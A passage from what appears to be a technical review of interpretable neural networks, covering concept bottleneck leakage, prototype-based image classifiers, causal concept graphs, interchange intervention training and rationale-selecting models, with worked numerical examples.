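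The simulated expert never makes a mistake, and for the birds it gives the network even more help. The original bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing", and a birdwatcher who correctly reported an unusual feather on a crow would contradict the training labels. Each species then has its own fixed list of 112 answers, so supplying all the "true" concepts for a photograph almost identifies the bird. Koh and colleagues replaced only concepts that were visible in the photograph, and they describe the results as optimistic.

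### What a score can carry besides its name

Suppose that two equally common species, A and B, both have striped wings, and that "striped wing" is the only concept. The network gives birds of species A a score of 0.93 and birds of species B a score of 0.97. The next layer multiplies the score by 200 and subtracts 190:

$$200 \times 0.93 - 190 = -4, \qquad 200 \times 0.97 - 190 = 4$$

These results convert to a 2% and a 98% chance of species B. Both scores read as "striped wing: yes", which is correct for both birds, so the reader gets the same explanation for opposite predictions. If a birdwatcher confirms the stripe on a bird of species A by raising its score to 1, the result is 10, and the network wrongly gives species B a probability of almost 100%.

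Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the score carries information beyond what the concept's name describes. Joint training encourages it. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, a score of 0.93 instead of 1 adds 0.073 to the concept loss, which $\lambda = 0.01$ reduces to 0.0007 in the total loss. Guessing between two species adds 0.69, so training favors a slightly less accurate concept score that helps tell the species apart. Concept accuracy does not reveal the leakage, because both scores are on the correct side of 0.5.

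Training $g$ separately does not solve the problem. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as their two concepts. The true answer was always no, so the concepts could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones, and a predictor should have been right 50% of the time. A sequentially trained bottleneck was right 69% of the time. Its scores depended on how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5 (a 9 presumably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does), and the second part of the network used these small differences.

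To show what happens when a concept is missing, the same team generated data with three independent properties and had a network predict whether at least two of them held, but gave it concepts for only the first two. In half of all cases, exactly one of those two holds and the answer depends entirely on the third, so the true concepts can't predict it better than chance. That limits their AUC to 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third property. Adding an unlabelled neuron for the missing property did not reliably help, since in some runs the neuron was only weakly related to that property.

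Concept whitening, a method from 2020, constrains a layer's axes instead of limiting what passes through it. A layer represents each image as a point in a space with many axes. The method removes the correlations between the axes, then rotates them so that example images of each chosen concept lie far along that concept's own axis. The remaining axes are not assigned to concepts, but the network can still use them to make predictions.

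Removing correlation does not make the axes independent. If $t$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $t$ and $t^2$ are uncorrelated, even though $t$ determines $t^2$. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network on digits, with one axis for "is a 1" and another for "is a 2". They could predict either concept, and also "is a 3", from any of the axes. The network still passed the method's own purity tests. Those tests reduce each concept's representation to a single value, but later layers receive the full representation.

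### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (final version 2026), measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about $y$, and the mutual information $I(a, b)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. The concepts-task leakage of concept $i$ is

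$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Leakage is the extra information the score gives about the answer, beyond what the true concept gives, as a share of the total uncertainty. For the two striped species, the score fully determines the answer while the true concept gives no information about it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

Interconcept leakage compares scores with each other. It uses $r(a, b)$, the mutual information of two quantities scaled by their entropies:

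$$r(a, b) = \frac{I(a, b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}, \qquad \text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ r(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

The leakage is above zero if the wing score contains more information about the beak score than real wings do about real beaks. Averaging over concepts gives one leakage figure for the whole model, and averaging over pairs of concepts gives another.

Ordinary accuracy scores can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both had perfect concept and task accuracy. They then replaced all the predicted concept scores with the true concepts. One model's task accuracy stayed perfect, but that of the other, trained with a $\lambda$ ten times smaller, fell to 67 percentage points below the best achievable from the true concepts. Both leakage measures were higher for the second model.

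The team tested how well the measures predict such failures by training dozens of models on each of eight datasets, six artificial and two real. The correlation between concepts-task leakage and the shortfall after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, with 0.72 for the bird photographs and 0.49 for images of skin lesions. Interconcept leakage predicted the shortfall slightly less well on most datasets, and an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, had almost no correlation with it on the skin lesions (−0.06). A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so a low leakage score is a weak substitute for testing the corrections themselves in a medical model of this kind.

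A low leakage score also doesn't guarantee that a network's concepts explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both measures for four designs. Concepts-task leakage was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and only 0.002 for a design called ECBM. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts, so nothing pushed its concept scores to carry extra information, and they didn't explain the answer.

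Another test catches some cases that such scores might miss. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a frog might get the concepts of a truck, and retrains the model. If its predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should drop to chance, which is 10% for ten classes, and any accuracy above that is leakage. The paper's own design, which models how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage in this test.

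### Why scores leak and what designers can do

Parisini and colleagues found four main causes of leakage. The first is a small $\lambda$, as in the example with the shapes. Raising $\lambda$ reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and very high values can make training fail or bring the leakage back.

Leakage also arises when the format used for a concept can carry more information than the concept needs. A yes-or-no concept needs one bit, but a probability can take countless values between 0 and 1. Models that passed on unbounded scores leaked more than those that passed on probabilities. Concept embedding models can carry even more, because they represent each concept by a list of numbers. Parisini and colleagues point to an earlier result in which such models kept essentially the same accuracy on the bird data after losing up to 90% of their concepts, which is hard to explain if their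 predictions depended on the named concepts.

Missing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts cover. If the model detects signs of spread in the image, it may learn to encode them in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about spread as well.

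The last cause of leakage is making the second part, $f$, too simple, which increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. Designers often make $f$ a weighted sum so that people can read its weights. But if the answer depends on a combination of concepts, such as a red wing together with a hooked beak, a weighted sum may be unable to express it, and training moves the combination into the concept scores. People can still read the weights, but the scores they apply to no longer match their names.

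They therefore advise designers to train several versions of $f$ on the true concepts before building a bottleneck, starting with a weighted sum. If even complicated versions are inaccurate, the concepts are incomplete, and the task doesn't suit this approach unless more concepts are added. The scores should not be able to carry more information than the labels they represent. The designer can then use the leakage measures to choose $\lambda$.

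The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, so that 0.93 and 0.97 both become a plain yes. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that bottlenecks with unrounded scores achieved high accuracy on two artificial datasets whose concepts were useless by design. Rounding reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected when the concepts are useless. But rounding also discards legitimate information about uncertainty, because 0.51 and 0.99 become the same answer.

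Rounding concept scores to yes or no doesn't guarantee that the concepts are meaningful, either. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own code, whatever the questions are. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digit images. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a related result for unrounded scores. If the classes are separable in $d$ dimensions, a number of random concepts proportional to $d$ is very likely to keep them separable. The paper therefore arranges the concepts in a tree of small decisions, each with its own few concepts, so that random ones no longer suffice.

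A softer remedy is to penalize the amount of information that passes through the concepts. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with such a penalty became steadily more accurate as the simulated expert corrected more groups of concepts. Models with rounded scores started far less accurate and reached high accuracy only after many corrections. They gained little from the first few, which are the only ones a busy person is likely to make.

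### Is some leakage harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should control leakage instead of eliminating it, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck recognised 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed neurons recognised 73.3%.

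Large hybrids usually respond badly to corrections, since $f$ can ignore the named scores. Espinosa Zarlenga added a training term that measures the error after all the named scores have been set to their true values. This trains $f$ to use true concepts well while the unnamed neurons supply what is missing. The hybrid then improved with corrections, and its concept scores were about as accurate as the strict model's. The two models also used the concepts similarly, sharing an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species. Two strict models that differed only in random starting point shared 4.5. Without the extra term, the hybrid and the strict model shared 2.0.

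Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that it is unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable, and notes that a strict model with 22 concepts cannot fully explain the species either. However, comparing the largest weights reveals little about the combined effect of 500 small ones. The hybrid classified about 26 more birds in every hundred correctly, although its concept scores were no better. For most of those birds, the reason for the right answer must lie largely in the unnamed neurons, where a reader cannot find it. The strict model makes more mistakes, but a reader can see everything that went into its answer.

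Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) object on different grounds in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They prove that the two conditions Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for harmless leakage are not enough. The first condition is that the unnamed part should contain all the information about the answer that the concepts lack. The second is that the information about each concept should stay in that concept's own score. For any concept predictor that sometimes errs, Verghese and colleagues can construct a case that meets the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes, but in which correcting the concept increases the average error by an arbitrarily large amount.

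They also point out that nobody corrects a hundred concepts. Suppose a network wrongly gives a bird a red wing and a red tail, and the next layer adds a point for the wing and subtracts one for the tail, so the two mistakes cancel out. If a user corrects only the tail, the remaining point for the wing may change the prediction to the wrong species. Training on fully corrected examples doesn't prevent this, because it never includes partly corrected ones. Verghese and colleagues therefore penalise any increase in error as concepts are corrected one at a time. Together with Espinosa Zarlenga's term, this penalty made harmful corrections much rarer and less damaging without reducing accuracy.

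### Comparing an image with stored examples

The second design doesn't require anyone to name concepts. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training photographs, called prototypes.

The first layers are those of an ordinary image network. They turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each containing a list of a few hundred numbers that describes one region. Each prototype $p_j$ is a list of the same length. There are ten for every species, or 2,000 for the bird data. The network measures the distance from every cell $z$ to every prototype and converts it to a similarity score, keeping only the best match for each prototype:

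$$s_j = \max_z\ \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.02 gives a score of about 3.9, while a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The last layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a stored woodpecker head and the wing scored 4.4 against a stored wing, and both scores counted towards that species. Anyone can check this sum, as in an additive network.

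Training has three stages. The first adjusts the early layers and the prototypes together, so that each training photograph has a cell close to one of its own species' prototypes and no cell close to those of other species. At this point a prototype is only a point in an abstract space, and nobody can look at it. The second stage, called projection, moves each prototype onto the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species:

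$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z} \lVert z - p_j \rVert$$

After projection, every prototype has a picture. Chen and colleagues prove that this step leaves confident, correct predictions unchanged if the prototypes do not move far. The third stage adjusts the final weights and pushes those linking each prototype to species other than its own towards zero. Otherwise the network could classify a bird as a sparrow mainly because it does not look like a crow.

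On cropped photographs, ProtoPNet recognised 76.1% to 80.2% of the birds, depending on which image network supplied its first layers. Its accuracy was between 3.5 percentage points lower and 2.9 points higher than that of the same networks without prototypes. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, similar to that of some of the best networks of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes to 30 per species.

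People usually see only the few highest-scoring prototypes, which may not be enough to explain the prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented network that has five prototypes for two kinds of penguin. One image scores 8 for "royal beak" and 3 or less for everything else. The weighted sums are 115 for royal penguin and 47 for emperor penguin, so the network predicts a royal penguin. A second image also scores 8 for the royal beak, but it scores 6 and 7 for two emperor features. The sums are now 115 and 137, so the network predicts an emperor penguin. The royal beak scores highest in both images, so a display that shows only the top prototype would give the same reason for opposite predictions.

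Their remedy is to select a set of facts about the similarities that guarantees the prediction, whatever the remaining similarities are. The geometry of distances helps keep this set small. If a cell is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the cell is at least 4 from the second prototype, which limits how much the second can contribute. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways.

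### Close to the network, unlike to the eye

These guarantees concern the numbers in the cells. But a person who looks at two matched pictures assumes that the network matched them for the reasons that make them look alike. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption in both directions.

Hoffmann and colleagues first looked for image parts that the network matches but a person would not. Starting from a correctly classified photograph, they altered pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for anyone to notice, and searched for changes that would move a match to another part of the photograph. In one example, ProtoPNet matched a stored image of a bird's head to the stomach of the bird in the photograph, with a higher similarity than it had given the real head. The team could move at least one of the five strongest matches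 in 99.5% of 200 photographs with one version of the network and 93.0% with another. In the examples they show, the predicted species stayed correct, so a user could not tell from the prediction that the explanation had become absurd.

The second experiment involved no attacker. The team saved the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint blocky marks. This could easily happen in practice if the photographs came from several sources. One of the resulting networks recognised 82.1% of the test birds when the test photographs were compressed in the same pattern, but only 46.1% when none were compressed. The photographs of the other species were the same in both tests, so accuracy on the affected species must have fallen by about twice the overall drop, or around 70 percentage points.

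The network had evidently learned to use the marks, but its explanations showed one wing next to another, so a person would assume that the feathers had matched. This is another form of leakage, because the similarity score carried information that the picture beside it did not convey. Hoffmann and colleagues expect it to matter most in medicine, where people are less able to notice a wrong match than with birds. If one hospital's scanner leaves its own kind of noise and that hospital treats the sickest patients, the network might match two tumour images because of the scanner noise rather than the tumours.

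Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately disturbed images reduced the success rate of the hidden changes from 99.5% to 34.0%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. For the JPEG problem, compressing random photographs from all species during training sacrificed much less accuracy. The network that had scored 46.1% on uncompressed photographs now scored 77.7%, about two points less than a network trained on ordinary photographs. But this works only if the designer already suspects compression. The asthma problem was also simple to fix, but only after someone had identified it.

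Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that hidden changes fool ordinary networks too. They present their results as a call for caution and accept that prototypes are often useful. But prototype networks, unlike ordinary ones, also show people pairs of pictures that are supposed to look alike.

Other repairs add information about the match or change the prototypes. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate explanation of each prototype after training. This explanation is post-hoc, so it needs its own test of faithfulness. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) looks for prototypes that respond strongly to several dissimilar things, such as a beak in one photograph and a foot in another, and splits them into more consistent ones. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) uses a geometric constraint to keep the prototypes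 of a class distinct from each other. These last two methods make prototypes more consistent or distinct, but two beaks can still match because of compression marks that people don't see.

*Engram Memory Network* (2026) scores how closely each image resembles its chosen prototype using LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic measures designed to agree with human judgments of similarity. It reports closer matches than competing designs produce. The paper calls the measures imperfect and says human judges would be ideal but were not feasible. The measures can also only show that two pictures look alike to people, and the JPEG experiment showed that the network can match similar-looking pictures for another reason.

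### Who supplies the labels

A concept bottleneck requires the most human work. For the X-rays, radiologists judged ten features of every knee in addition to the overall grade, and most of these judgments came from a single radiologist instead of a consensus. Koh and colleagues suggest that the extra work may be small if a doctor has to look at the image anyway, and that a good set of concepts can reduce the number of patients needed. For the birds, annotators marked 112 features and made enough errors that the majority vote was necessary. Concept whitening requires only a set of example images for each concept, which can come from another dataset.

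ProtoPNet needs only the species label for each bird, plus a box around the bird if the designer wants cropped photographs. Parts such as wings are not labelled, so the user has to compare two patches side by side and decide whether they match in shape, colour or something else.

Some newer concept bottlenecks avoid human labels by having a language model propose the concepts and a second model, trained on captioned pictures, score each image for them. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, these bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and they work only for concepts that people can put into words and the second model can recognise, which excludes many specialised tasks. Parisini and colleagues expect them to leak much as sequentially trained bottlenecks do. They recommend testing these designs first on data that people have already annotated, because the leakage measures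 need true concept labels for comparison.

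## What does a causal constraint add?

A concept bottleneck predicts each concept separately, then uses them all to predict the answer. But real concepts affect one another. Smoking, for example, causes lung cancer, which causes coughing. Some designers therefore build these causal relationships into the network, so that people can also ask what would happen if something changed.

### Causes and interventions

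A structural causal model has an equation for each of its variables. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes and from a term $U$, which stands for everything the model leaves out and has a known probability distribution. A three-variable model of the pneumonia patients might be

$$A = f_A(U_A), \qquad C = f_C(A, U_C), \qquad D = f_D(A, C, U_D)$$

where $A$ is asthma, $C$ is intensive care and $D$ is death. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect, so asthma points to care and death, and care points to death.

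Suppose that 90% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients get intensive care. With it, 5% of asthmatics and 4% of the others die. Without it, 20% and 10% die. (All these numbers are invented.) An intervention, written $do(C = 0)$, replaces the equation for care with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. Here it means that nobody gets intensive care. For asthmatics,

$$P(D \mid A = 1) = 0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.065, \qquad P(D \mid A = 1,\ do(C = 0)) = 0.20$$

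For the other patients, the two figures are 9.4% and 10%. Asthma therefore looks protective in the hospital's records, but it doubles the risk of death without the extra care. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk without that care.

### Causes in the world and causes in the network

A designer who calls a network causal may mean that its parts mirror causes in the world, or only that the parts named in an explanation cause the network's output. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that infers smoking from lung cancer, then heart attacks from smoking. Changing the lung cancer entry changes the model's output, so an explanation that names lung cancer is faithful to the model. But in the world smoking causes lung cancer, so curing the cancer would not make a patient stop smoking. Similarly, the asthma graph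 in the additive model showed asthma lowering the predicted risk, although asthma did not protect patients.

De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a model causally transparent if its user can understand the causal structure of its decisions, and causally reliable if that structure is consistent with real-world causes. The heart attack model is transparent but not reliable.

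### Arranging concepts in a graph

The network built by Dominici and colleagues computes its concepts in the order of a causal graph. It uses the image to predict the concepts at the start of the graph, then computes each remaining concept from its parents (the concepts with arrows pointing to it) and from numbers extracted from the image. The final answer is also a node in the graph.

One dataset shows squares and hearts. A heart on the right is always large, a heart at the top is always red, and the answer is yes if the object is both large and red. Suppose the network mistakes a heart in the top right corner for a small blue square. If someone corrects the shape, the network recomputes the size and colour, and then the answer. In an ordinary bottleneck, the size and colour scores would stay wrong until someone corrected them too.

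An expert can supply the graph, or an algorithm can derive it from the concept labels before training. The network can also learn the graph during training, which starts with possible links between all pairs of concepts, adjusts their strengths, drops weak links and penalises loops.

The team disturbed photographs of celebrities to cause errors, then corrected some of the concepts. In the network with a learned graph, seven corrections raised accuracy on the remaining labels by about 15 percentage points. Ordinary bottlenecks needed every concept corrected for a similar gain. Before any disturbance, the network with a learned graph got 78.2% of the labels right, slightly less than an ordinary bottleneck (79.0%) or a black box (79.6%).

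None of this shows that the arrows point in the right direction. For the squares and hearts, the learned graph made size determine shape, the reverse of the rule used to generate the pictures. The network with this graph still got 99.44% of labels right, and a version with the correct graph got 99.40%. For the faces, the learned graph had an arrow from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick", while a graph from a causal discovery algorithm had the opposite arrow. The networks using these two graphs differed in accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

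Corrections cannot reveal a reversed arrow either, because knowing an effect helps to predict its cause. If we know that an object is large, we can conclude that it is a heart, even though its size did not make it one. A network can use this clue only if its arrow is reversed, because changes pass only from causes to effects. Dominici and colleagues therefore recommend using the learned graph to verify and control the model, not to understand the data.

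### Looking for the right arrows

De Felice and colleagues try to find causal arrows that match real causes. Their method first searches the data for variables that depend on each other. The data often fit both directions of an arrow equally well, so the search leaves those links undirected. For each of these links, a language model then retrieves relevant documents and decides whether the first variable causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. It answers ten times, and the method keeps the most common answer.

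The team tested this on data simulated from five published causal graphs:

| Subject | True arrows | Errors in an ordinary bottleneck | Errors after data search | Errors after language model | Accuracy with learned graph | Accuracy with every arrow altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung disease | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 71.4% | 70.2% |
| Cell proteins | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| Car insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 | 66.4% | 67.2% |
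| Patient monitoring | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 | 62.5% | 61.4% |
| Hail forecasts | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 | 74.1% | 72.4% |

The learned graphs are much closer to the true graphs than the graph of an ordinary bottleneck, in which every concept points straight to the answer. The language model helped most with the cell proteins, but for that graph the team supplied the documents itself, apparently including the study that the graph came from. All five graphs are public benchmarks, so the language model's training data may also have included them. It would have neither advantage in a new field. Accuracy also depends on the amount of data. With 100 examples instead of 10,000, the hail graph had 56 errors.

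The last two columns are more worrying, because accuracy barely changed even when De Felice and colleagues reversed, removed or added as many arrows as the graph contained. They present this as robustness, but it also means that accuracy can't be used to check the graph, since a badly wrong graph would produce almost the same accuracy as a good one.

The reason lies in how the network computes each concept $V_i$ from its parents $V_j$:

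$$V_i = \sum_j \theta_{ij}(x)\, V_j$$

A person can read this weighted sum, but another network computes the weights $\theta$ for each input $x$. Even with a single parent, a freely chosen weight can give $V_i$ almost any value. De Felice and colleagues use this to prove that their model can approximate any function, whatever its graph. Information can therefore leak through the weights as well as through the concept scores. In one of their sample explanations, a negative weight on "tuberculosis or lung cancer" outweighs bronchitis, so the network predicts no breathlessness. The graph correctly links tuberculosis and lung cancer to breathlessness, but a doctor would expect them to make it more likely.

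In a test with coloured digits, a correct graph kept a shortcut out of the network's final step but not out of the layers that process the image. All the odd digits were green in the training images, but in the test images all the even digits were green instead. The data search linked colour to oddness, and the language model removed the link. The network still failed on the test images because its early layers had learned to rely on colour. When given the true digit, it judged odd and even correctly about 90% of the time, the largest improvement of any model tested.

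The same gap affects a fairness test on an invented hiring task, in which "attractive" influences "should be hired" only through "qualified". With "qualified" fixed, switching the "attractive" score had a 0% effect on the decision. In one ordinary bottleneck, the effect was 12% before "qualified" was fixed and 22% after. But the weights leading to "should be hired" still depend on the photograph, so an applicant's looks could influence the decision without passing through either score. The test would miss this influence because it switches the score without changing the photograph.

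### Why fitting the data is not enough

The difficulty extends beyond these designs. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove that structural causal models whose equations are neural networks can represent any structural causal model with discrete variables, including the effects of every intervention. They also prove that fitting observational data almost never guarantees the right effects, because other networks fit the same data but predict different effects.

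Their example concerns diet and blood pressure. A quarter of people have a hidden factor that keeps them off a high-vegetable diet and gives them a 75% chance of high blood pressure. People without the factor have a 37.5% chance when they eat the diet. Since nobody with the factor eats it, the records show a rate of 37.5% among those who do. If a programme put everyone on the diet, the rate would be

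$$0.75 \times 0.375 + 0.25 \times 0.75 \approx 0.469$$

Two wrong networks could fit these records perfectly. One treats diet as the only cause of blood pressure and predicts a rate of 37.5% under the programme. The other treats blood pressure as a cause of diet, so it predicts that changing diets would leave the population rate unchanged at 51.6%. More records of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

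If no hidden factor affects two variables at once, the true graph and the records together determine the effect of every intervention. In the diet example, even the true graph is not enough. About 21% of the population eat the diet and have high blood pressure. Another 44% don't eat it, and the records contain no evidence of what it would do to them. The rate of high blood pressure under the programme could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 65%.

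Xia and colleagues test this by training two networks with the same graph on the same records, pushing one towards the largest effect that fits the records and the other towards the smallest. If the two networks agree, the graph and the records determine the effect. If they disagree, the program reports failure, which is more useful to a doctor than a wrong number reported with confidence. The test assumes the graph is correct, so its result can be wrong if the graph is wrong.

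### Training a network to compute in a chosen way

The causes of a network's own output are easier to find, because researchers can intervene on the network as often as they like. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses such interventions for training. Its method, interchange intervention training, starts from a simple causal model of the task. The designer assigns each intermediate variable of that model to a group of neurons, and training gives those neurons the variable's causal role.

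Suppose the task is to compute $(a + b) \times c$, and the causal model first adds $a$ and $b$ and then multiplies by $c$. One swap looks like this:

| Run | $a, b, c$ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Second input | 6, 1, 9 | 7 | 63 |
| First input with the second input's sum | 2, 3, 4 | 7 | 28 |

The program runs the network on 6, 1, 9 and records the values of the neurons assigned to the sum. It then runs the network on 2, 3, 4, overwrites those neurons with the recorded values and runs the later layers. The causal model gives 28, so the network should too. If the network outputs 20, those neurons probably make no difference and the network gets the sum from elsewhere. An output of 36 would suggest that they carry only the first number, since $(6 + 3) \times 4 = 36$.

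Training treats any departure from 28 as an error. It adjusts the layers after the swap and also the earlier layers that produced the swapped values. Over pairs of inputs $b$ and $s$, it minimises

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{causal model's answer after the swap},\ \text{network's answer after the swap}\big)$$

Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero for every pair, the causal model is a correct simplified description of how the network computes its answers. In practice the loss stays above zero and the program samples only some pairs, so the constraint is soft. The share of swaps that give the right answer measures how well it holds.

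A network can answer correctly on ordinary inputs and still answer incorrectly after a swap. A tiny network for logical AND gave the right answer for all four possible inputs but for only 26 of 32 swaps. A single training step corrected the other six.

In a larger test, each image contained four handwritten digits in a square, and the top left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The training images left out certain digits in certain positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right. An ordinary network scored 99.1% on the training images and 0% on test images with the missing combinations. Interchange intervention training raised the test score to 93.9%, and the network gave the correct output for 94.9% of swaps. The improvement depended on swaps between different positions, which train the network to treat a digit the same way wherever it appears. Without them, the test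 score was 0.1%.

Simpler methods could achieve much of that gain in accuracy. An ordinary network scored 90.9% when trained with extra images made by exchanging quarters of existing ones. Stronger evidence that the method helps with explanation comes from a language task, where the network judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. With extra training examples, the network answered perfectly, but very few swaps gave the correct result. With interchange intervention training, it was nearly perfect on both, so only that network's causal model was a good account of how it worked.

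The method did less well in a navigation task. When commands required movement in a new direction, accuracy rose from 0% to only 0.3%, or to 14.7% when the network also learned to predict the intermediate values directly. Results also depend on which neurons are assigned to each variable. In the digit task, assigning the variables to layers near the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, and notes that different assignments can give different results.

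In arithmetic, the causal model is right by definition, but a causal model of blood sugar might leave out exercise. A network trained to follow that model could pass every swap test and still mislead a patient who is about to go for a run.

### When nobody knows whether the graph is right

A doctor who uses a network with a causal graph can learn something about the network even if she does not know how accurate the graph is. She can change a concept and see which later concepts and predictions change. Dominici and colleagues describe a model of heart attack risk that estimates income from gender. A user can see that link in the graph and remove it, whether or not the graph describes the world accurately.

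She can't safely use the graph to decide on a treatment, because an arrow can be wrong even when accuracy is high, corrections succeed and swaps are correct. To detect a wrong arrow, she needs evidence from outside the network, such as a randomised trial or her own medical knowledge.

An explicit graph does make her knowledge easier to apply. The learned graph for the celebrity faces treats heavy makeup as an effect of smiling and high cheekbones, which anyone would reject at a glance. The one error in the lung disease graph was a missing arrow from a visit to Asia to tuberculosis, and a doctor checking its eight variables might notice that too. She would have much more trouble with a graph as large as the hail forecasting one, whose 56 variables form 1,540 pairs.

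A neat graph may also make a bad model more convincing. *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) warns that someone could deliberately use a wrong graph to conceal a biased algorithm. For example, an employer could draw a graph in which gender affects pay only through experience. Explanations based on that graph would never list gender as a direct cause of pay, even if the network had inferred gender from other information in the application.

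## Can a network point to the evidence it used?

A designer can add an explanation module to a network instead of restricting how it computes. In the simplest kind, a selector picks a few words, pixels or measurements from the input, and a predictor uses only those. The prediction can still depend on the rest of the input, because the selector reads all of it before choosing, and its choice of features can encode the answer.

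### A selector and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a pair to predict star ratings from beer reviews. For a review that gave a beer's looks five stars, a good selection would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The selector gives every word a probability and draws a yes or a no for each one, which produces a mask $z$ of ones and zeros. The predictor receives only the words marked 1 and estimates the rating $y$. Nobody labels the right words. Instead, both parts train together to minimise

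$$(\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The loss adds two penalties to the error in the rating. Each selected word adds $\lambda_1$, and each switch between selected and unselected words adds $\lambda_2$, which favours phrases. Selecting five consecutive words in the middle of a review adds $5\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$, while selecting five scattered ones adds $5\lambda_1 + 10\lambda_2$.

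For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance. The figure for an attention model was 80.6%. This is good evidence that the selections are plausible, but it doesn't test whether they are faithful.

INVASE, a design from 2018, applies the same idea to any list of features. It maximises the average of

$$\log q\big(y \mid m(x, s)\big) - \lambda\,|s|$$

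where $s$ is the mask, $m(x, s)$ is the input with the unselected features blanked out, $q$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the right answer, and $|s|$ is the number of selected features. L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning to Explain*, needs no penalty because the designer fixes the number of features in advance. Its purpose was post-hoc, so $y$ was the output of the model to be explained. But Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, show that all three designs maximise versions of one objective, and that a designer can train such a pair either on another model's outputs or on the true answers. With true answers, the pair is itself the model and explains its own predictions.

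Training the selector takes a trick. Ordinary training follows the slope of the error, but a mask entry jumps from 0 to 1 with nothing in between. Lei and colleagues use trial and error. The program draws a few masks for each review, computes the cost of each, and moves the selector's weights $\theta$ against the average of

$$\text{cost}(z)\; \nabla_\theta \log p(z \mid x)$$

which makes expensive masks rarer relative to cheap ones. These averages are noisy. INVASE reduces the noise by comparing each result with that of another network that receives the whole input.

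L2X replaces the jump with a steep but smooth function. It adds random noise $G_i$ to each feature's log-probability and computes the weights

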